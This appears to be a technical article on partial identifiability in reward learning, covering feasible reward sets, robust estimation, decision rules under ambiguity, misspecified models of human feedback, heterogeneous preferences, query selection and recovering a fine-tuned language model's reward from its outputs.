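Even if U has many features, each edit gives one linear inequality in their weights. Finding the lowest or highest value of a proposed change is then a linear program, a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves these quickly even with thousands of unknown weights. The base weight λ can also be unknown, because the earlier formula for the correction term is linear in λ.

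Scheid and colleagues warn that testing only a finite grid of candidate values can make the interval too narrow. If developers tested w only at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, the values that fit would be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Caveats would then appear to be worth at most 0.1, when the true upper limit is 0.25. An ensemble of reward models can make the interval too narrow in the same way.

Linear programs can also handle tasks with several steps. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard fact that a policy is optimal for a reward r exactly when some function v of the states meets two conditions. In every state, v must be at least the value of each action, r(s, a) + γ·E[v(s′)], and the policy's total reward from the starting states must equal v there. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so a linear program can search over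 every reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal. A comparison between two runs adds another inequality and doesn't require the Bradley–Terry formula.

In the earlier two-state example, suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 4 and that someone always takes action a. This choice implies only that r(a) + 0.5·r(t) is at least r(b). If a now ends the episode, its lead over b, r(a) − r(b), could be anything from −2 to 4. A method that returned one fitting reward would give a single number from this range without showing that other values are possible.

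Kim and colleagues work from a limited number of recorded runs, so they loosen the constraints slightly to keep estimation error from excluding the true reward. Degenerate rewards, such as one that is zero everywhere, are also a problem because they fit any behaviour. One of their remedies is to select the reward that puts the demonstrator furthest ahead of a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. This reward is useful for training, but it doesn't show how much the feasible rewards differ.

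People who correct a model are rarely optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keep the set of rewards consistent with every limit. Each new demonstrator shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged. In one test, 20 simulated demonstrators each knew a different shortcut through a grid. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy scored below the maximum under the learned reward. Going from 1 demonstrator to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043, compared with 0.564 to 0.550 for a method based on the softmax rule.

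Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest selecting a single reward for a language model by maximising how much better the demonstrators score than the pretrained base model. This assumes that the base model is much worse than the demonstrators, which may be wrong when people correct only a greeting. The limits on each person's shortfall are also hard to know. The paper suggests tuning unknown limits, but a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

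Neural-network reward models don't have this linear structure, but developers could still train two networks to fit the same comparisons while disagreeing as much as possible about a particular reply. The range is at least as wide as the disagreement they find, and it could be wider because training may not find the largest disagreement.

### The worst case for an intended use

The importance of a set's width depends on how developers plan to use the reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) therefore defines a problem by both its feedback and its intended use. Each piece of feedback limits the true reward to some set, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all the feedback. The intended use specifies the possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad it is to choose x if r is the true reward.

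| Intended use | Output x | Loss if r is the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in a given environment | A policy | The best possible total reward minus the policy's total |
| Imitating a given policy | A policy | The gap between the two policies' total rewards |
| Estimating how much better one policy is than another | A number | The error in the number |
| Learning the reward itself | A reward function | Its distance from r |

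Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss:

x* = the x that minimises max L(r, x), with the maximum taken over all feasible r

The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for that use. If it is too large, developers must get more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

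When the output is a number, the midpoint of the interval minimizes the worst possible error, which is then half the interval's width. For caveats, the estimate is −0.125 and the error is at most 0.375. An arbitrary w from the feasible set could be wrong by the full width, 0.75.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It accepts comparisons between runs, comparisons between policies, and demonstrations by people who fall short of the best policy by at most a known amount. It has three steps:

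1. Estimate from recorded runs how often each policy takes each action in each state, and learn how the demonstrators' environments work.
2. Search the feasible set for the smallest difference between the policies, m, and the largest, M. The search alternates small changes to the reward with changes to the penalties for violating constraints.
3. Return the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the half-width, (M − m)/2.

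Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies every constraint by some margin.

In one example, Rob-ReL is applied to a simulated person, Alice, who places different values on passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The algorithm estimates how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. From one demonstration and five comparisons, Rob-ReL bounded the difference between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

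Using the midpoint halves the worst error for any interval. The half-width is more useful to a developer. Here the interval includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't establish which policy Alice prefers, and the estimate of 0.2 alone wouldn't show that. The problem had only three unknown values, and Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm exact information about the policies and the environment, so the example shows how the method works but not how wide the bounds would be for a realistic task.

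### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that a use of a reward tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if any two rewards that the source cannot distinguish give the same result. The earlier classification of data sources uses the same test. The decision to add dates tolerates our uncertainty about w, because every feasible weight favours adding them. An estimate of how much dates would help does not tolerate that uncertainty, although its error is at most 0.125.

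Soft-optimal behaviour reliably ranks policies only in the environment where researchers recorded it. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight change in the transitions between states removes this guarantee, because the feasible set then contains rewards that are a distance of 1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The same happens if the discount changes, provided that actions affect which state comes next.

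These results cover rewards of any size. In the earlier example, an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and has an average reward of 2. If the odds shift to 51 to 49 and both rewards lie between 0 and 4, the new average must lie between 1.96 and 2.04. Many uses could tolerate that error, but a yes-or-no test would still report a failure. Lazzati and Metelli criticise the test for this reason and add that it is hard to apply except in simple cases.

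### Sampling error and the width of the set

So far the endpoints have been exact. In practice developers estimate them from limited data, which adds sampling error to the width of the set. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski proposed a confidence interval for this situation in 2004, and *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) describes it as a standard tool. It extends each estimated bound outwards by a multiple z of its standard error:

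[lower bound − z·(its standard error), upper bound + z·(its standard error)]

*Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) explains how z depends on the width. For 95% confidence, z is about 1.96 if the bounds coincide, as in an ordinary confidence interval, because the estimate could be too high or too low. If the bounds are far apart, z is about 1.645. A true value near the upper bound could then fall outside the interval only at the top, so the whole 5% chance of error can be on that side.

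Suppose developers estimate the bounds for caveats as −0.5 and 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.06. The confidence interval runs from −0.60 to 0.35. As in the earlier example of the sum, more data of the same kind would remove only the extra 0.10 at each end.

This interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but it is less likely to contain the whole identified set. If the errors in the two bounds are independent, it contains both true bounds only about 90% of the time.

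When several weights are unknown together, two endpoints can't describe the identified set. Victor Chernozhukov, Han Hong and Elie Tamer developed confidence regions for such cases in 2007. Their approach uses a criterion function that is zero for values in the identified set and positive for all others, as Molinari explains. For w, the criterion could be the squared distance from the interval between 0.25 and 0.5, which is zero at 0.4 and 0.01 at 0.6. The confidence region contains every value for which the estimated criterion is below a cut-off, which allows for constraints that appear broken only because of sampling error.

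Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over w that expresses what the developers believed before seeing the data. The data rule out values outside the identified set, but they can't change the relative probabilities of values inside it, because those values all predict the same data. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that, as data accumulate, they locate the set, and the prior alone determines the probabilities within it.

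A flat prior isn't neutral, because the result depends on which quantity it is flat over. If every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, every w between 0.25 and 0.5 is equally likely afterwards, and caveats have a one in three chance of being beneficial. Developers could instead put a flat prior on 1/w, the number of units of brevity that are worth 1 unit of accuracy. This number lies between 2 and 4, and caveats are beneficial if it exceeds 3, so the chance becomes one in two. More edits of the same kinds would not narrow the gap between the two figures.

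The flat prior on w also gives a 95% probability interval from 0.256 to 0.494, which is narrower than the identified set. Reporting only that interval would present part of the prior as evidence. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) avoids this with a Bayesian analysis of the set itself, which requires no prior on the quantity inside it.

### Deciding on an undecided change

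Developers who can't get better evidence still have to decide whether to add caveats. Leaving the summaries alone is worth 0, and adding caveats is worth between −0.5 and 0.25. The main decision rules treat this choice differently.

| Rule | What it looks for | Decision on caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The best worst-case value | Reject, because 0 is better than −0.5 |
| Minimax regret | The smallest worst-case regret | Reject, because 0.25 is smaller than 0.5 |
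| Minimax regret with randomising | The same, allowing a random choice | Accept with probability 1/3 |
| Bayesian | The highest average value | Accept if the average w is below 1/3 |

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the true w. If the developers add caveats with probability p, their average regret is 0.5·p when caveats are as harmful as possible and 0.25·(1 − p) when they are as beneficial as possible. The worst-case regret is the larger of these two values, and it is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. It is then about 0.17, compared with 0.25 if the developers never add caveats.

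We cannot rule out any of these answers as clearly inferior. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) show why in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. They study a policy maker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo, using noisy data that may not reveal which is better. They prove that every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in all cases and better in some. In the caveats example, accepting is better if w is below 1/3 and rejecting is better if w is above 1/3.

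**Maximin** protects the person from changes that make things worse, which is valuable when an agent could delete files or send money. But it gives no weight to missed benefits. If caveats were worth between −0.01 and 100, developers following maximin would still reject them. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that noise makes the rule more extreme. Any procedure that sometimes accepts a change can do harm in some possible case, so maximin keeps the status quo regardless of the data. In our example, developers who used maximin to choose a procedure before seeing noisy edits would reject even the dates.

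Maximin also depends on what we count as zero. The calculation above gives the unchanged summary a value of 0 for every w. If we instead count all 4 units of its brevity, leaving it unchanged is worth at least 4 × 0.25 = 1. Adding caveats leaves 1 unit of brevity and gains 1 unit of accuracy, so it is worth at least 1.25 and is now the maximin choice. Measuring from the existing summary makes sense because that is what the person would otherwise get. But if the base model's output is harmful, keeping it is not a safe default.

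Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only differences between options, which are all that comparisons can identify. It counts missed benefits as well as harm and doesn't need a prior. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) recommends it as reasonable when a prior is hard to form, and notes that critics find maximin unreasonably pessimistic. But the answer depends entirely on the two ends of the interval, however unlikely they are. If the upper limit for caveats rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the probability of accepting would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, even if nobody thought 0.5 plausible.

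Randomising has its own drawbacks. The developers could add caveats to a third of all summaries, which gives the same average regret if each summary's effect is separate, but readers might find the inconsistency worse than either policy. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, with noisy data and a wide enough identified set, infinitely many rules minimise the worst-case regret, and some recommend quite different actions for the same data. They single out the rule that randomises least often. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) averages the square of regret instead, which penalises large regrets more heavily, and finds that the best rules always split the population between the two options.

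A Bayesian decision needs no randomising and accounts for how plausible each value is. The flat prior on w gives an average of 0.375, so caveats have an average value of −0.125 and the developers should reject them. A prior that gave an average of 0.3 would raise the average value of caveats to 0.1, and the developers should then accept them. This dependence on the prior is acceptable if the prior comes from good evidence, such as the weights of similar people. If the prior is a convenient default, the decision depends on that default, and two teams with different defaults could disagree indefinitely.

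As a compromise, the developers can consider several priors. If every prior they find reasonable gives an average w below 1/3, they can add caveats without choosing a single prior. If the priors lead to different choices, they can minimise the worst-case average regret across the priors. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) finds that this may again require randomising, and that a rule chosen before seeing the data can differ from the choice that looks best afterwards.

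For a reversible matter such as caveats, a Bayesian decision with a defensible prior seems better than one based on two extreme values. For an action that could do serious and permanent harm, the protection from maximin outweighs the benefits that may be lost by using it.

### When the model of the person is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the constraints are true. Suppose that in a third edit the person gives up 1 unit of accuracy for 2.5 units of brevity, which implies that w is at least 0.4. The feasible set shrinks to [0.4, 0.5], and caveats now seem certain to do harm, with a value between −0.5 and −0.2. But perhaps the person's true weight is 0.3, and they didn't notice that their cut had removed an important fact. Caveats would then be worth 0.1. The feasible set would exclude the true weight, and we couldn't detect the mistake from the three edits alone.

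A larger mistake might have been visible. If the person had given up 1 unit of accuracy for only 1 unit of brevity, w would have to be at least 1, which contradicts the limit of 0.5, so no value of w would fit. An empty set shows that some assumption is false, but not which one. The person may have made a mistake, may weigh brevity differently in different documents, or may care about a feature that the developers left out.

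The set is empty only if the assumed model makes the observed behaviour impossible. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness excludes this case by requiring that the model be able to explain any data the person might produce. The soft-optimal model fits even a loaded die, as we saw, so the set is never empty under that model when the person's policy gives every action a positive probability.

Skalse and Abate work out how wrong a model can be before it leads to a wrong reward:

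- If researchers assume that people are soft-optimal, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if people really are soft-optimal. The assumed temperature may be wrong.
- If researchers only need the best policy, a close relative of the soft-optimal model is more forgiving. In this version, people apply the softmax rule to each action's value, assuming that they act optimally afterwards. The inferred reward has the right best policy as long as people take the best action most often and every other action sometimes.
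- If researchers assume that people always act optimally, no departure from that assumption is safe.
- If researchers use the wrong discount or the wrong transitions between states, even a small error can lead to the wrong best policy.

The earlier agent, which sometimes chose between two greetings by tossing a coin, meets the weaker condition. The softmax rule therefore correctly identifies the better greeting, though it can be wrong about how much better it is.

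Skalse and Abate prove that, under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, a tiny departure from the model can make the inferred reward completely different. They acknowledge that their proof uses people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes, and that such people may be rare. The rewards of people with strong preferences may therefore be easier to infer than the theorem suggests.

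Sampling error can also make an estimated set empty even when the model is right. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) re-examines bounds from a series of behavioural experiments. For one task, which measured effort without a bonus, the estimated lower bound was 0.343 and the upper bound was 0.331. No value could satisfy both, but a contradiction this small could easily be due to chance. The proposed method still gave a confidence interval of 0.318 to 0.356.

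*Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments* (2018) suggests relaxing the constraints just enough for some value to fit. If the model is right, the relaxation needed should shrink to zero as data accumulate, so if it doesn't, the model is wrong. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives a Bayesian version of this check by calculating the probability that the identified set is empty.

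Using only some of the constraints can hide a contradiction. Suppose one team uses the two original edits and finds that w lies between 0.25 and 0.5, while another uses only the edit that implies a weight of at least 1. Each team gets a non-empty set, so neither detects a problem, but no value of w belongs to both sets. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves that this can happen in a broad class of models. When no value satisfies all the constraints, two outer regions may each be narrow and still contradict each other. Developers who use an outer region because it is easier to compute should therefore check that the full set of constraints has a solution.

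They can also allow for mistakes from the start. If each of the three edits, including the one that gained 2.5 units of brevity, may have made the summary worse by up to 0.25 points, the set for w widens from [0.4, 0.5] to [0.3, 0.625], which includes the true weight of 0.3. Dates are still worth at least 0.375, but caveats are undecided again, with a value between −0.875 and 0.1. The 0.25 allowance has to come from evidence other than the edits, such as a study of how often people overlook lost facts.

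If no such study exists, developers can calculate how large a mistake would overturn each conclusion. Adding dates would be harmful only if w exceeded 1. The person's choice to give up 2 units of brevity for 1 unit of accuracy would then have made the summary more than 1 point worse. The case against caveats is much weaker. It fails if w is below 1/3, which requires the edit that gained 2.5 units of brevity to have made the summary only about 0.17 points worse.

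## Observations that narrow the set of possible objectives

The two original edits left w between 0.25 and 0.5, too wide a range to tell whether caveats would help. The developers could show the person the same summary with and without caveats and ask which is better. If the person compares them carefully and picks the one with caveats, w lies between 0.25 and 1/3, and the developers can add caveats without knowing w more precisely.

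Resolving other ambiguities requires a different kind of observation, such as corrections to a second model, behaviour in a changed environment or choices among three options.

### A second base model

In the earlier example, corrections changed the probabilities of a stock greeting (A), a personal greeting (B) and no greeting (C) from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and every base weight λ fitted the record. Suppose developers now observe corrections to a second base model, whose probabilities for A, B and C are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Which values of λ remain possible depends on what stays the same when the base model changes.

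| What stays the same | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correction term, with λ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| The correction term, with λ = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| The total objective U | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

If the correction term is the same for both models, we can calculate λ. For two replies y and z, let G0 be log(π0(y)/π0(z)), the gap under the first base model, and let G1 be the same gap after correction. Let G0′ and G1′ be the gaps for the second model. The formula for the correction term gives d(y) − d(z) = α·G1 − λ·G0 for the first model and α·G1′ − λ·G0′ for the second. Setting these equal gives:

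λ = α·(G1′ − G1) / (G0′ − G0)

Suppose α = 1 and we compare B and C. If the second corrected policy is (0.09, 0.36, 0.55), the corrected gap falls from 1.79 to −0.41 and the base gap falls from 1.10 to −1.10. Both fall by 2.20, so λ = 1. If the second corrected policy is the same as the first, (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the corrected gap doesn't change and the formula gives λ = 0.

This test follows from the separation argument and is not a published method. It assumes that d, λ and α are the same for both models. If α is unknown, the test gives only the ratio λ/α.

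Three greetings provide two independent gaps for one unknown, λ, which allows a partial check of the assumptions. For example, if the second corrected policy is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), B and C give λ = 0.82 but A and B give λ = 0, so at least one assumption is false. The base models must also differ enough to estimate λ precisely. If their gaps differ by only 0.1, an error of 0.05 in a corrected gap changes λ by 0.5.

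Even a precise λ shows only how much of the base model's behaviour carried over. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that the best policy within a fixed KL distance of a reference model again has the form π0·exp(r/β). If developers train both models on one reward with the same β, the test gives λ = α = β, whatever people think of the base models' habits. If they drop the KL penalty and use only an entropy bonus, the test gives λ = 0, so in both cases λ reflects a training setting.

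When people edit the drafts themselves, λ depends on their behaviour, but it can reflect effort as well as approval. Someone who doesn't bother to add a missing greeting will send more emails without one when the second model writes the drafts.

A result of λ = 0 doesn't show that the person rejects the base model's habits either. They may approve of everything the first model does except its greetings, and apply the same standard to every draft. U is then the same for both models, but d differs. If each model's log-probabilities are counted with λ = 1, the correction term is higher for B than for C by 0.69 points with the first model and by 2.89 with the second, which rarely writes a personal greeting. To find out whether people endorse a habit, developers would have to ask about it directly, in a comparison where neither option needs editing.

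### Changed environments and discounts

A change of environment or discount can remove the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. In the two-state example, action a earns a reward and leads to state t, while action b ends the episode. With a discount of 0.5, the agent's behaviour gives one equation:

r(a) + 0.5·r(t) − r(b) = 0.5

Suppose the same agent, with a discount of 0.8, chooses a 80% of the time. This corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points:

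r(a) + 0.8·r(t) − r(b) = 1.4

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.3·r(t) = 0.9, so r(t) is 3 and r(a) is 1 less than r(b). Under the shaped rewards, where r(t) is −1, the agent would choose a only 55% of the time, so the new observation rules them out.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A single soft-optimal policy is consistent with any choice of state values, each of which implies a different reward. But two policies that are soft-optimal for the same reward must imply the same reward for each action in each state, which gives one linear equation per action and state. If the two environments or discounts differ enough, either no reward fits both policies or the reward is identified up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms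 of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if some non-trivial shaping in one environment changes the rewards exactly as some shaping in the other does.

The two-state example narrowly fails this condition. The agent never returns to its starting state, so adding the same number to the rewards for a and b doesn't change any of its choices, and the common level of those rewards remains unknown.

The two policies may come from different people, as in the restatement in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but both people must have the same reward. Researchers must also know the temperature, the discounts and how actions change the state. A person's discount is hard to measure and harder to change, so changing the effects of actions is usually more practical, for example by removing one of an agent's tools.

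The estimate of r(t) is unreliable when the two discounts are close. With discounts of 0.5 and 0.8, an error of 0.02 in the difference between the two leads changes the estimate by 0.07. With discounts of 0.50 and 0.51, the same error changes it by 2.

A deadline can have the same effect as a second environment. On the last step of a task, an agent considers only the immediate reward and the final outcome, while on earlier steps it also considers what will follow. Cao and colleagues prove that these changes in behaviour can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward for each action stays the same over time and the value of the final outcome is known. The proof also requires that the agent can reach every state and that its actions vary enough in how long they keep it in each state.

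Developers could apply either method to a base model. If one reward fitted its behaviour in both environments, they would know r0 up to its level and scale. They still wouldn't know ω, the weight of r0 in the person's objective.

### People who want different things

Developers often pool corrections from many people, and the pooled record may hide disagreement. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) consider a large group in which each person makes one comparison. A person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights differ between people. If half the group has one set of weights and the other half has the same weights with the signs reversed, the group's choices split evenly on every comparison. However large the group is, the record looks the same as if everyone were indifferent.

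Choices among three options can distinguish a population with opposing preferences from an indifferent one. Suppose half the people score a formal opening at 2, a neutral one at 0 and a chatty one at −2, and the other half reverse these scores. Each opening wins half of its comparisons against either of the others. But when people choose the best of all three, the neutral opening wins only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

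Using a theorem from econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that a single choice among three or more options from each person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people. Several conditions must hold:

- People choose by the softmax rule.
- The options vary enough in every feature.
- The options people see don't depend on their preferences.
- Extreme weights are sufficiently rare.

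The distribution shows how common each preference is, but not who holds it. To learn one person's weights, developers would need at least as many varied comparisons from that person as there are features.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. When users chose between two options, the trained models predicted the preferences of the opposite personalities with 52% and 55% accuracy. With three options, accuracy rose to 58% for both but fell from 65% to 63% for the third personality. When the researchers supplied the true personalities and plenty of data, accuracy was between 71% and 77%. The third option helped, but much less than the theory predicts for unlimited data.

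Developers could also repeat questions or let people abstain. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how both methods distinguish lasting differences between people from answers that people gave only because they had to choose. In the example above, someone comparing the formal and neutral openings twice would give the same answer 79% of the time, while an indifferent person would do so 50% of the time. Repeating questions works only if people judge afresh each time instead of remembering their first answer.

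Pooled comparisons can also hide how strongly a minority feels. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people give one reply 1 point and another 0.5. The remaining 10% find the first reply offensive and give it −10, against 0.5 for the second. The first reply's average score is −0.1, below the second's 0.5, but it still wins 56% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons would score the first reply higher. Even if developers knew everyone's scores, they would still have to decide whether averaging them is a fair way to combine preferences.

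### An unknown choice rule

The results so far rely on the softmax rule. Kallus makes the weaker assumption that the chance of someone preferring one reply to another rises with the reward gap at an unknown rate. The relationship must be the same for every prompt and person, which excludes the disagreements just described.

Suppose reply A beats reply B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula can't fit these results, because it would require A to beat C 88% of the time. But if a larger gap in score always means a higher percentage, the two equal percentages still imply equal gaps, so A leads C by twice as much as it leads B. With enough replies and gaps of many sizes, developers can find every gap up to a common scale, but if they have only two replies to each prompt, they may learn only which gaps are larger.

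Kallus shows that developers don't need to know the scale of the rewards to find the policy with the highest reward within a fixed KL distance of the reference model. Doubling every reward leaves that policy the same. The developers must still choose the distance, and the comparisons don't show how far the person wants the model to move from the reference model.

Kallus tested the approach on synthetic data and on a Qwen3 language model, and describes the experiments as proofs of concept.

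### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

When developers can choose the questions, they can avoid comparisons that add no information. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) calculates how many comparisons it takes to find the compatible rewards, those that correctly predict a person's answers to all possible comparisons.

A one-step task with 100 combinations of state and action has 4,950 possible pairs to compare. If the person always picks the better option, developers who write all their questions in advance may need every pair, since any two options could be neighbours in the person's ranking. If the developers choose each question after seeing the previous answer, the problem becomes one of sorting, and they need roughly 660 questions in the worst case. If each answer revealed the exact probability of preferring one option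 to the other, 99 questions would be enough, because each would give the size of the gap between two options.

These numbers grow in proportion to the number of steps in a task if the person's objective is a sum of rewards for individual steps. Otherwise, developers would have to ask about every complete run, and a task with five steps and 100 combinations at each step has ten billion possible runs.

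Drago and colleagues prove that, when people always pick the better option, leaving out one necessary question can produce the largest possible error in the reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10, and a person prefers A to C and B to C, but nobody asks them to compare A with B. One reward that fits these answers gives A 10 points and B almost none, and another does the reverse. The error is in the reward itself, so it may not matter if the system never has to choose between A and B.

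Under the Bradley–Terry model, the most efficient questions compare replies that people rate almost equally. Measuring the gap between two replies takes about 13 times as many answers when one wins 98% of the time as when they are evenly matched. The best plan is therefore to compare each option with the next one in the ranking, and Drago and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for a nearly optimal sequence of such comparisons. They regard this advice as a possible drawback of the model, because we would expect clear preferences to be more informative. The plan is also risky if people answer close questions carelessly, for example by choosing whichever reply appears first.

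Drago and colleagues assume that developers can construct any run they want to ask about. But in a log of edits, the base model writes the drafts, so a comparison they need may never occur.

### Recovering the objective a model was trained on

Researchers have also tried to infer a language model's objective from its outputs. Three studies fine-tuned small models on a known reward, usually a classifier's score for avoiding toxic text. The researchers then looked for a reward that scored the fine-tuned models' outputs above the original models' outputs, and compared this reward with the known one.

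At best, this design can recover what fine-tuning added, up to a scale, but not the base objective r0. Suppose each pair contains one output from the fine-tuned policy π1 and one from π0, and the researchers fit the Bradley–Terry model as if someone had always preferred the π1 output. With unlimited pairs and a flexible enough reward, the best fit is log(π1/π0) plus a constant for each prompt. If training with a KL penalty reached its optimum, this fit equals the training reward divided by β, again plus a constant for each prompt.

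Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, studied models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from harmless comments with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The researchers also retrained the original models on the recovered rewards:

| Model | Toxic outputs before training | Trained on the known reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
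|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The larger model is a weak test of the method because fine-tuning on the known reward had barely changed its behaviour. The researchers also gave the method toxic outputs from before fine-tuning and harmless ones from after it, so they had already selected the distinction the method was supposed to find.

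For the smaller model, eight versions of the reward, saved at different points in one training run, performed about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Because all eight came from one model trained on one reward, their differences are evidence of ambiguity rather than of disagreement between people. Joselowitz and colleagues nevertheless consider the variety useful because it might reflect different human preferences.

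*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gave extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. It used 20,000 pairs for each family of models. A model retrained on the recovered reward produced toxic outputs about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the known reward.

The method also provably shrinks the set of rewards that fit the comparisons, by requiring a larger score gap on the difficult pairs without adding evidence. If one output is preferred to another, gaps of 0.5 and 2 both fit that preference. Requiring a gap of at least 1 would exclude the gap of 0.5 even if it were correct.

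The table gives results for the versions of each method that use the softmax rule. Separation is the chance that a harmless text scores higher than a toxic one. Distance measures how far the recovered reward is from the known reward after adjusting for level and scale, so lower is better.

| Method | Separation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.71 |
| Extra weight on failures, found using true labels | 0.909 | 0.63 |
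| Extra weight on failures, found without labels | 0.922 | 0.82 |

In Patel and colleagues' own figures, the version without labels was the furthest from the known reward, although they write that it came closest. It was also the best at separating toxic from harmless text, so good classification does not show that a method has recovered the right reward.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Bou and colleagues divided the pairs into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. In a model with 1 billion parameters, a logarithmic measure of the distribution's spread was −196 with one round and −897 with five. Accuracy on pairs barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.2%. They interpret the narrower distribution as a large reduction in ambiguity.

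Their approximation could exaggerate this reduction because it treats the weights of different features as independent. In the driving example, a lorry was present exactly when the car was in the right lane, so the record determined only the sum of the two weights. Suppose the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1 and the data determine their sum to within 0.1. The correct standard deviation is then about 0.71 for each weight, but an approximation of this kind would give 0.10. Using that result as the next prior would make the error worse.

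The retraining results are stronger evidence that the later rounds helped. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing meaningless fragments. Training on rewards from later rounds produced coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the known reward did.

The estimated uncertainty also helped find suspicious outputs. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the uncertainty distinguished the affected outputs from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

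Bou and colleagues repeated the study with a reward for helpfulness. The recovered reward ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly for the 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour, and that they used an automated score instead of human judgement.
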